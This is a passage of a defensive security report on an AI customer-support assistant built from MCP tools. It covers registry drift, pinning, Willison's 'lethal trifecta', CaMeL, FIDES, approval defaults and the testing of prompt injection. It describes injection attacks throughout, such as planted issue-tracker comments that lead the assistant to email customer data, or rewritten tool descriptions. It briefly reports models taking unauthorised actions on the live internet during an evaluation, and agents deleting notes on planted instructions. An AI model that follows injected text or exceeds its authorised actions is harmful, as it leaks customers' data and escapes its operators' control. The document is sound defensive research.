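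The main government guidance on what to include is a voluntary list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). It has seven groups of fields: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The system fields include how data flows between components and to outside services, which would help a reviewer trace the route from the issue tracker to outbound email. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the guidance to change as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

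The list covers some parts of the support assistant better than others. Its dataset fields are for data used during the model's own life cycle, such as training and evaluation data, so the only obvious place for the help-centre pages is as a database under "system components". The list has no separate field for the system prompt or a tool's permissions. The working group considered a field for how much an application can decide by itself and acknowledged that it was relevant to security, but left it out, partly because countries may handle the matter through other rules. CISA's guidance, published two months later, has 17 data fields for all software and adds none for AI.

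Some of what the company needs to record doesn't fit either format well. A document snapshot of the help centre may be out of date within an hour if a writer edits a page. CISA wants a new bill of materials for every software update, but counting every edited page and public comment as an update would produce thousands of bills. CISA already worries that cloud services change so often that these bills could overwhelm both senders and recipients.

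The other gap is in recording which components may be on together. CISA defines a dependency relationship as one component needing another to work. The last line of the assistant's record is nearly the opposite, since it says that two components must not be on together. The company could put this rule in a free-text field, but other companies' software would not be able to enforce it. OWASP's announcement describes lists of permitted tools but does not mention rules about which tools may be on together.

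Researchers have proposed several extensions to fill such gaps. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) introduces a record of each tool's description, parameters and approval steps, because an MCP server both runs code and influences the model's plans. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding system prompts and the initial contents of an agent's memory. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records permissions and digests in CycloneDX so that existing vulnerability scanners can read them. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Santos, 2026) adds monitoring for changes while the software runs.

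Dutta and Moharir tested their extension on 13 open-source agents. The extension covered 14 of 16 capabilities, compared with 1.5 for existing AI bills of materials, but they chose the 16 capabilities themselves. They also made 33 changes, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program identified the type of every change. But they made these changes in the records, not in running agents. If an outside firm changes its server and nobody updates the record, a program that compares records will find no difference.

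### How often MCP servers change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often such changes happen in the official public MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server under a name that other software looks up. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three things the registry tracks: the description, the packages to install and the remote endpoints.

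| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,600 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change. About nine in ten of the servers in the second row had a rewritten description, and some of those edits surely only corrected typing errors. The 370 moved endpoints are fewer but more serious. An application that had already installed one of these servers could send its requests, and any customer data in them, to a different machine under the same server name. Only servers with a remote endpoint can move like this, so the rate among those servers must be higher than 4.2 per cent.

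Kraishan expects that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the application can tell a migration from a takeover. Li and Gao (2025) explain how a takeover could happen in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. Many directories only link to code stored elsewhere, so if a developer deletes or renames an account, an attacker may be able to claim the old name and inherit the link. Some setup examples on the directory mcp.so also exposed the server owners' access tokens, which an attacker could use to alter the server.

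The census can't detect changes to tool definitions, which are the changes that most affect a language model. None of the 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry has nowhere to store one. A server's operator can therefore rewrite a tool's description without leaving a trace in the registry. The true rate of change must be at least as high as the measured rate.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation would typically be out of date the same day. This probably overstates the problem for established servers, because developers often correct a first release within hours, and a company that installs the server six months later may see less frequent changes.

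Kraishan also fetched the source code of 14,353 servers and searched it for text patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. The search flagged 11.1 per cent of the servers for at least one high-severity weakness, most often that anyone on the network could use the server without logging in. One person checked 294 flags by hand and judged 56 per cent of them correct. That share ranged from 93 per cent for unpinned dependencies to 17 per cent for command injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a command. Correcting for the false flags lowers the estimated share of servers with a high-severity weakness to about 7.6 per cent.

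The pooled figure slightly understates the scanner's precision, because the sample took 42 flags from each kind of weakness, however rare. Weighting each kind by the number of servers flagged gives a precision of about 0.68. A bigger limitation is that only one person reviewed the flags, and a second reviewer might have judged them differently.

Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity flag. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both the changes and the flags. The comparison did not adjust for code size, and larger servers also had more flags. A silent change is therefore better treated as a reason to inspect a server more closely than as evidence of a flaw.

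A server's number of GitHub stars, the usual sign of popularity, had almost no correlation with its number of flags (0.008, where 1 would be perfect). Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a high-severity flag were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, which raises the odds. Stars, size, age and the other visible facts explained very little of the variation in flags, so the company can't rely on popularity to choose safe servers.

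### Pinning the components

A version pin is a record of the exact version or digest of a component that an application is allowed to use. For a package, the installer computes the downloaded file's digest and stops if it differs from the recorded one. An instruction to install the latest version, or any version above 2.0, is not a pin.

Pinning a server may not pin the libraries it loads. Kraishan found dependencies without a fixed version in about 2.8 per cent of the scanned servers, after correction. The company can avoid this by building the server once, with all its libraries, into a container image (a sealed bundle that runs the same way everywhere) and pinning the image's digest.

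This doesn't work for a server that an outside firm runs. The company can only pin the server's host address and the digest of its tool definitions, then stop using the server if either changes. Kraishan recommends recording the host when an application first connects and reporting any later difference to the user. But if the server was already malicious at that point, the company will have pinned the malicious version. If the server's code is public, the company could instead run its own copy.

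Hosted models are even harder to track. Providers commonly offer a model under both a snapshot name and an alias. The snapshot name usually includes a date and should always refer to one version, while the alias moves to a newer version when the provider chooses. The company should use the snapshot name, but it still has to trust the provider not to change the model behind it. The company never receives the model's weights, so it can't compute their digest, which would be the strongest check on the component that reads every customer's message. Under the G7 guidance, the inventory should list the digest as unknown in such cases.

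Snapshots also expire when providers retire old models. In the example record, the pin on the answering model will fail on 12 June 2027 whether or not the company has chosen a replacement. The company needs a calendar reminder as well as the date in the record, set early enough to leave time for testing.

### Comparing the record with the running system

The host can check tool definitions every time it connects to an MCP server, because the check takes little computation. It requests the definitions, puts them in a fixed order, computes their digest and compares it with the recorded one. It should do this before any definition reaches the model. Li and Gao surveyed four popular hosts and found that they fetch the latest definitions when they restart or reconnect, so a tool that someone approved last month may have different instructions today.

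The company should also check the record for components that no longer exist. Li and Gao found that a host might still try to call a deleted tool if the tool's name remained earlier in the conversation, so after removing a tool, the company should end any conversations that used it.

Another check is whether the model that encodes customers' questions matches the one that built the document index. This check would have caught, on the first day, the mismatched index that Paul and Nandy described.

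A change behind a fixed model name leaves no digest to compare, so the company has to look for changes in behaviour. It could regularly send the model the same set of planted comments and count how often the model follows them. Suppose the normal rate is 5 per cent and the company accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, it needs roughly this many runs before the change and again after it:

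n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a rise from 5 to 15 per cent, n is about 140, which the company could manage every day. It grows to about 2,200 for a rise from 5 to 7 per cent, so small changes will often go unnoticed. Even with no change, a daily check would raise a false alarm about 18 times a year, so it makes sense to repeat the check before alerting anyone.

The response should depend on what changed. If a tool's host or definition has changed, the host program can switch the tool off until someone has reviewed the change. A new filter version that nobody approved should trigger an alert the same day. Edits to the help centre are normal, and if every edit triggered an alert, the team would soon ignore all of them. The company therefore only needs to log these edits, unless the editor isn't one of the 14 people in the record.

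### Pinning or updating automatically

A pin makes results repeatable. If the assistant leaks data on Tuesday, engineers can rebuild Tuesday's configuration and investigate, and a test from last week still applies to the running application. But pins also delay security fixes. If the company reviews its pins once a month, a fix will wait about 15 days on average and sometimes a full month, while attackers can read the public description of the flaw.

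A company that pinned the Git server from the previous section to a version from the summer of 2025 would have kept all three flaws until someone changed the pin, while automatic updating would have installed each fix soon after its release. But the September release fixed one flaw by removing the tool for creating repositories, so any automatically updated application that depended on that tool would have stopped working without warning. Automatic updating would also install a malicious release as quickly as a fix.

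It also changes the application faster than anyone can examine it. If the servers behind the assistant's 12 tools each released a new version every week, the company would have 624 changes a year that it had not chosen.

For most components, it is better to pin the version and automate the search for updates. A program checks for new releases every day, proposes each update, and starts the required tests. Security fixes get a deadline of a few days, and other updates can wait for the monthly review. This takes staff time, and a company that can't meet the deadlines might be safer letting well-maintained libraries update themselves.

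The help-centre pages should stay live, because a frozen page with last year's prices would mislead customers. A dated snapshot is enough for investigators. An abandoned server's pin will never go out of date, since no new version is coming, but any flaw in the server will remain until the company repairs or replaces it.

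## Restricting combinations so that fewer need testing

The host can block outbound messages once a conversation contains text from the issue tracker, whichever model the company uses. The same kind of rule can cover whole groups of tools, so the company can rule out many configurations without testing them.

Telling the model in the system prompt never to email customer data would not be enough, because the model might follow the planted comment instead.

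### Assume-guarantee reasoning

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component guarantees a property on the assumption that the other components meet their own guarantees. Together, the guarantees imply a property of the whole system. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the method as standard for verifying concurrent systems, in which many parts run at once, because it avoids checking every combination of component states. Extending it to language models is still an open problem because their outputs vary.

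*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example contract that would suit a support assistant. It requires the agent to issue refunds only within an authorised limit, and assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. A monitor follows the agent's tool calls and reports a failure if the agent violates the requirement.

The company can avoid the open problem by not asking the model to promise anything:

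| Component | Promise | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Host | No session can read outside text, read private data and send data out | The inventory labels every tool correctly |
| Each tool | It does only what its label lists | Nobody has changed the tool since the last review |
| Chat window | It loads no images or links from addresses that the model supplies | None |
| Answering model | None | None |

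If these promises hold, a stranger's comment can't make the assistant send customer data to the stranger. The table includes the chat window because the web address of an image or link shown there can contain data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click, can pass stolen information to whoever runs the site at that address.

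### What the rule excludes

The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for the three capabilities in the host's rule. A forbidden tool set for the support assistant contains at least one of the four tools that read outside text, at least one of the three that read private data, and at least one of the two that send data out. It can contain any of the three harmless tools. The number of forbidden sets is therefore:

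(2^4 − 1)(2^3 − 1)(2^2 − 1) × 2^3 = 15 × 7 × 3 × 8 = 2,520

The restriction rules out 2,520 of the 4,096 tool sets, or 61.5 per cent. Each tool set can be combined with 720 choices of the other components, so the restriction removes 1,814,400 configurations and leaves 1,134,720. The company still needs to test some of the remaining configurations for other faults, such as wrong answers.

The rule excludes more tool sets if the document index accepts outside text, for example from a customer forum. Every session then reads outside text, even with all four of those tools off, so the first factor becomes 2^4 and the number of excluded sets rises to 2,688 (65.6 per cent).

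In both counts, the customer's question is classed as trusted, but a customer can also type an injection. The records tool limits the damage because it returns only the current customer's data. The internal wiki has no such limit, and the assistant's reply would give the stolen page directly to the customer. The company should keep the wiki off in customer sessions unless customers are allowed to see every page.

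### What the company loses, and how to recover some of it

Every permitted tool set fits into one of three kinds of session:

| Session | Example of what still works | Example of what stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing out | Compare an invoice with a known bug and answer in the chat | Email the receipt |
| Reads no private data | Read a bug page and alert another system | Discuss the customer's account |
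| Reads no outside text | Look up an invoice and email it | Read a file that the customer uploads |

Suppose a customer asks whether a known bug caused the second charge in March, and also wants a receipt by email. The host can split the work between two sessions. The first, which cannot send anything out, reads the bug page and the invoice and answers in the chat. When the customer clicks a button to request the receipt, the host starts a second session with an empty context, access to billing and email, and no access to outside text.

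The button should pass only fixed values, such as the customer number and the month. If the host also passed a summary from the earlier session, that summary could include the planted comment. Shared storage creates the same problem. If a session saved notes from the issue tracker to the internal wiki, later sessions would treat that outside text as private and trusted.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar restriction to each session and treats a fresh context as a new start. It also allows a one-way switch within a session. For example, an agent can browse the internet and then read internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate. The support assistant's host could automatically switch off the remaining capability once a session has used any two. The assistant would then still have email in sessions where the customer never asks about a bug.

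Meta's rule is stricter than Willison's in that it counts any tool that changes something, including a billing tool that issues refunds, not only tools that send data. If a task needs all three capabilities in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

A session with only two capabilities can still cause harm. For example, one that reads outside text and can send email, but has no access to customer data, could send phishing messages from the company's address. The company should count its own email account as a sensitive system, because Meta's rule covers this case only if it does.

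### Least privilege and sandboxing

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. For example, the email tool may only need to write to the address on the customer's account. The host can fill in that address, so the model never chooses the recipient. Instructions planted in a comment could still change the message, but not its recipient.

The company could then treat email as harmless under the rule, as long as nobody can change the address on file during the same session. Only the webhook would still count as sending data out, and the number of forbidden tool sets would fall from 2,520 to 15 × 7 × 1 × 2^4 = 1,680. Narrowing one tool would therefore allow 840 more tool sets, including those that make it possible to email a receipt after reading the issue tracker.

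A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. It could have limited the damage from the commands that the Git and Filesystem servers could run when used together. But users often have to turn sandboxing on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that it is optional in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in OpenClaw, another AI agent. OpenClaw's documentation also warns that its sandbox is not a perfect boundary.

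A sandbox can't assess the contents of a message it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox allows outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still cause sensitive data to be sent in a plausible email. To prevent this, the host needs a record of where the data in each call came from.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to build an agent that follows it:

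| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Ask for an unsuitable action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any outside text | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly classified |
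| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | Falsify the text that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The host deletes the user's request after turning it into a query | Influence the query |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The action selector could send a customer the link to the March invoice, but it couldn't explain the two charges on it, because the model never sees them. With context minimisation, the model would turn the question into a billing query, and the host would delete the question before the model wrote its answer, so a customer could no longer talk the assistant into offering a discount. Follow-up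 questions would be harder to handle, since the model wouldn't know what the customer had already asked.

The patterns deliberately limit what an agent can do, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees with current language models.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a program. For the customer with two charges, the program might be:

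```
charges = billing.read(customer, "March")
page    = tracker.read("bug 4182")
answer  = reader("Can this bug cause double charges?", page)
email.send(customer.address, charges, answer)
```

The reader is a second model with no tools. A comment on the bug page might make the reader give a false answer, but the comment can't add a line to the program or change the recipient. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the lines one at a time, tracks where every value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. If the planning model had taken the email address from the bug page, the interpreter could block the call because the address came from a stranger.

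This program reads outside text, reads private data and sends an email, so the simple rule would forbid it. CaMeL can allow it because the interpreter tracks individual pieces of data rather than the session as a whole.

The drawback is that the planning model can't react to what it hasn't read. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on tool call results. A request to read the bug page and carry out whichever repair it recommends would fail.

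Reports differ on how much CaMeL lowers task performance. Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, calls the loss comparatively modest. Kolluri and colleagues cite reductions of up to 30 per cent in completed tasks for CaMeL and similar designs. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences, partly because it writes a whole program where other agents write a single tool call.

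### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft that lets the planning model see more and restricts what it can do afterwards. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

When the application combines data, it also combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people who could read every input may read it. Suppose the customer and the billing staff may read an invoice, while the support and billing staff may read a wiki page. Only the billing staff may read a summary of both:

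{customer, billing} ∩ {support, billing} = {billing}

Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents, so the host would not send the summary to the customer.

Adding one untrusted page to a conversation would normally make the whole conversation untrusted and block its access to many tools. FIDES delays this by storing the page's contents under a variable name. The planning model can pass that name to a tool without processing the contents, or have an isolated model extract information from them. If the isolated model is limited to a yes-or-no output, an attacker can influence only one bit, and the company may decide to accept that risk.

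Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and averaged the results over five runs. The basic agent in this table has no variables:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
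| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. Hiding data in variables reduced the number of successful attacks, but only the policy checks brought it to zero. Those zeros are the results after a manual review, because AgentDojo had counted three successes against FIDES with checks. The researchers excluded cases in which the policy had blocked the harmful call or allowed the action, and cases in which an attacker only altered some text. Whether altering text should count as a successful attack depends on what the company needs to protect.

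Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks on average than a basic agent with policy checks. The four completion rates average 84 per cent for the unprotected agent and 50 per cent for FIDES with checks, a drop equal to about a third of all tasks. Some of this drop came from the model's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 per cent.

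Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, built a successor called PRUDENTIA. It gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask a person to endorse untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the person approves the email once instead of approving each action.

With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

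Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but they assume that the person always spots and rejects a malicious action. Endorsement makes that assumption more important, because one careless click can let the agent follow every instruction in an email.

### How the guarantees can fail

All these designs depend on correct labels, and the support assistant already has a wrong one. Its inventory lists the web-page tool only as a way to read outside text, but fetching a page also sends the requested address, which can contain customer data, to whoever runs the site. If the host also labeled this tool as sending data out, the rule would exclude 2,968 tool sets instead of 2,520, so the host currently permits 448 sets that it should forbid. Meta's remedy is to let the agent visit only addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones that it constructs.

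Reading a tool's code doesn't always reveal what it can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers. A code scanner detected both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, while running the servers in a sandbox exposed all nine. The sample is tiny, and the misses may reflect one scanner's weakness with JavaScript, but the result supports checking tools' labels by running the tools.

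FIDES, CaMeL and PRUDENTIA also assume that tool descriptions are honest. Their guarantees don't cover an operator who rewrites a description after the company has approved it, so the company still needs to compare digests whenever the host connects. *APPA* (2026), a later design that can also handle unlabelled tools, explicitly states that its checks hold whatever the model does, but only if the tool contracts and labels they rely on are sound.

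Even correct labels don't protect the assistant's answer. A comment on the issue tracker could falsely say that customers should ignore double charges, and the assistant might repeat this without calling a tool. FIDES normally treats replies to the user as harmless. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could make the isolated model produce an empty summary. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks using false data instead of instructions succeeded about half the time without a defence and about a quarter of the time against two versions of CaMeL.

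FIDES also does not prevent indirect leaks. If the assistant calls the billing tool only for customers with overdue accounts, someone who can see the sequence of calls learns who is overdue without reading a record. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because doing so would block most useful work after an agent had read anything confidential.

Labels can also become too restrictive over time, which researchers call label creep. Each new piece of data can add restrictions but never remove them, so the application may end up unable to do anything in a long conversation. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated many arrangements of agents and tools and found that better arrangements reduced label creep but could not eliminate it, so a person or program eventually has to remove labels.

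*Sightline* (2026) automates part of this by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call. It removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. That may be a good trade-off for a calendar assistant, but a company that adopts it no longer has a guarantee that holds for every input.

### Destructive tools that nobody has to approve

When a rule would block something useful, the usual solution is to ask a person for approval. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary, and often the only, defence in MCP applications. However, *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of these applications don't ask for it by default.

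The host can ask the user before it forwards a call, or the server can send a question for the host to show, which MCP calls elicitation. Some server developers leave it to the host to ask, but many host developers also leave this to someone else.

The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. They defined a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. By this definition, the support assistant's email and webhook tools are destructive. Two language models classified a sample of the tools. People checked 60 of the results and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58.

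An estimated 90 per cent of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server (95 per cent confidence interval 82 to 95). Most of the others accepted a confirmation setting that the model could fill in itself. Of 168 tools that prompted a person for confirmation by default, 130 could run even if the host was unable to show the prompt.

Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 popular open-source host products. Thirty-two had no approval step by default, including all 16 kits that developers use to build their own agents. The researchers then paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 finished applications. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, nothing required a person to approve the call. The figure fell to 47.5 per cent when they added seven closed-source applications, whose behaviour they took from documentation.

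These are shares of possible pairings under default settings, not of users or actual calls, and they depend heavily on which hosts the researchers chose. But a live test suggests that the missing step matters. The test used planted text to instruct agents to delete an extra note. Four low-cost models deleted it in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, deleted it in none of 240 runs. The test doesn't show how often the strongest current models would comply.

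Yao and colleagues also calculated what different defaults would achieve for the 25 applications:

| Change | Destructive pairs without approval |
|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% |
| Every host shows the server's questions | 56.7% |
| Every host asks unless the server labels the tool safe | 5.4% |

The last option works best, but it relies on labels that a server's author can get wrong, and wrong labels account for the remaining 5.4 per cent. It would also interrupt people much more often. Among pairs whose tool looked destructive but was not, the share that interrupt the user would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent.

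Frequent approval requests make people careless, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. Suppose the company's staff approve 200 outgoing messages a day and one in 20,000 is malicious. They would see a malicious message about once every 100 days, after approving nearly 20,000 harmless ones, and few of them would still be reading carefully by then.

The company therefore has to turn on approval in its own host and reserve it for calls that its other rules neither allow nor block. Receipts to the address on file can go out automatically. An email to any other address should wait for approval from a person, who needs to see the recipient, the exact data and where each came from. The host should generate the approval request from its own records, because a model writing the request could follow instructions in the planted comment.

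## Testing a sample and testing again after each change

The host's rules still permit more than a million configurations of the support assistant. Testers need to check that the rules work and to look for faults that no rule prevents, such as false answers copied from a planted comment. The work has six steps:

1. Choose the factors, meaning the components and settings to vary.
2. Choose a small set of configurations that covers their combinations.
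3. Choose the attacks and the places where they enter.
4. Repeat each test often enough to measure a rate.
5. Set a pass rule before seeing any results.
6. Decide in advance which changes trigger which tests.

The host's rules are the easiest part to test, because the host is an ordinary program. A script can try to open a session with each of the 4,096 tool sets and check that the host refuses every forbidden one. No model has to run, so this takes seconds. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide, recommends sending made-up tool calls straight to the access checks for the same purpose. But the script would not catch a wrong label, such as the one on the web-page tool, because the script and the host read the same inventory.

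### Covering arrays

In a covering array, every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. This one covers every pair of settings (t = 2) for three of the assistant's tools:

| Test | Issue tracker | Customer records | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so these four tests cover every pair of settings that all eight possible tests would cover. However, an array built to cover pairs may not cover every combination of three settings. This one has no test with all three tools on, so it would miss the planted comment's data leak.

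The whole assistant has 17 factors: five with between three and five choices, and 12 tools that are on or off. The pairs of values to cover are:

- 143 pairs among the five larger factors
- 19 × 24 = 456 pairs of one of their 19 values with one of the 24 tool settings
- 66 × 4 = 264 pairs of settings for two tools

That makes 863 pairs. Each configuration contains 136 of them, so seven configurations might seem enough. But the five document sets and four answering models alone form 20 pairs, and a configuration can contain only one of these. The minimum is therefore 20. The same argument gives the minimum for larger combinations:

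| Combinations covered | Number to cover | Minimum configurations | Runs | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 863 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 40,000 | 11 hours |
| Triples | 10,741 | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | 160,000 | 44 hours |
| Quadruples | 92,888 | 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 | 480,000 | 5.6 days |

The run counts assume the same 200 attack texts as before, with ten runs each. At one US cent a run, even testing the quadruples would cost only $4,800. Real arrays are often larger than the minimum, because the software that builds them can't avoid all repetition.

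Under the current tool labels, the session rule forbids 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of the triples. The software must leave these out and still cover all the others.

Extra factors add little testing. Three settings each for the number of retrieved chunks and the randomness of the model's wording would multiply the possible configurations by nine, but would not change any of the minimums in the table. The company should therefore include such settings, along with the host's version, since GPT-4.1 leaked data in one client but not in another.

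The array spreads a modest number of runs widely. The configuration that customers actually use deserves many more runs than any other.

### How many factors real faults involve

The case for covering arrays comes mostly from research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to be true at once for each known fault to cause a failure. They analysed 329 error reports from a data-management system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and compared them with earlier studies.

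None of the failures involved more than six conditions. In recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures. Testing pairs was less effective on planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where it found over 80 per cent of some kinds of flaw but only about half of those in the engine and interfaces. The interface result matters because composed applications consist largely of interfaces.

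The medical figure covers only the 109 of 342 recalls that recorded enough detail to count the conditions, and the missing cases may well include some of the more complicated ones. Still, NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that later work covering thousands of failures also found no failure involving more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors gives very strong assurance but does not guarantee that testers will find every defect.

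Kuhn and colleagues' argument depends on two conditions, and the assistant meets neither. The software's behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events, but the leak depends on the order of the assistant's tool calls. Each factor must also have few distinct values, or values that testers can group by how the software treats them, but nobody knows how to sort comments into groups that a language model will treat alike.

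The old studies also counted accidental failures. Faults that need six conditions are rare partly because the conditions seldom occur together by chance, but an attacker can create several of them on purpose. In most of the programs studied, a test that met the right conditions would reveal the fault, but a model may follow the same injection only once in ten attempts.

The assistant's data leak may already reach the limit of six factors. It requires a tool that reads outside text, a tool that reads customer records, a tool that sends email, a model that follows the comment, a filter that misses the comment and a system prompt that fails to discourage the model from following it. Covering every combination of six factors takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 configurations, and more if the comment also varies.

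Covering arrays are still useful for finding accidental clashes between components and for choosing where to run the attacks. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests measuring the share of combinations that a test set leaves out. For example, 20 configurations can cover at most 20 of the 80 combinations of document set, answering model and system prompt, leaving at least three-quarters untested.

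### Choosing attacks and where they enter

OWASP AI Exchange recommends starting with a published collection of attacks, adapting them to the application, and pairing each one with an automatic check. For example, an attacker might post a comment on a bug page asking the assistant for another customer's invoice. The check would look for that invoice in the outgoing mail, because the assistant's chat reply could look normal even if the attack worked.

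Each test attack should follow the same route as a real one. Testers would post the comment on a copy of the issue tracker and let the usual software fetch and filter it, since pasting it directly into the model's input would skip the defences. For the help centre, they would add a page and wait for the index to include it. Some planted pages should be only loosely related to the question, because retrieval sometimes returns those too. OWASP AI Exchange also advises testing long conversations separately, because a model that refuses a request at first may comply several messages later.

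The test copy needs invented customers and a mail server that can't reach the outside world. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which models under evaluation took unauthorised actions on the live internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured or deliberately connected to it.

A study using the AgentDojo benchmark shows how much the entry point matters. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases (*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 2026). Each case gives the agent a legitimate task and plants an instruction to do something else. A program then checks the final state of the simulated environment to see which of the two the agent completed (*Heads of Security*, 2026).

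Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran 13 models on AgentDojo. They put exactly the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, and kept everything else the same. Two models changed places dramatically:

| Model | Success rate, text in tool output | Success rate, text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
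| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9 per cent) swapped order when the text moved from one entry point to the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank on one entry point is a poor guide to its rank on the other. A company choosing between these two models based on a test of tool outputs would pick Gemini 3 Flash, and would be highly vulnerable if an outside firm rewrote a tool's description.

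Testing only tool outputs understated a model's worse rate by a mean of 9.1 percentage points and a median of 1.4. How well defences worked also depended on the entry point. Repeating the user's instruction reduced attacks through tool outputs but left models much more exposed to attacks through tool descriptions, while a filter that read the descriptions reduced both. Sakib and colleagues did not adapt the attack wording to each model, so the rates are not worst cases.

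### How many times to run each test

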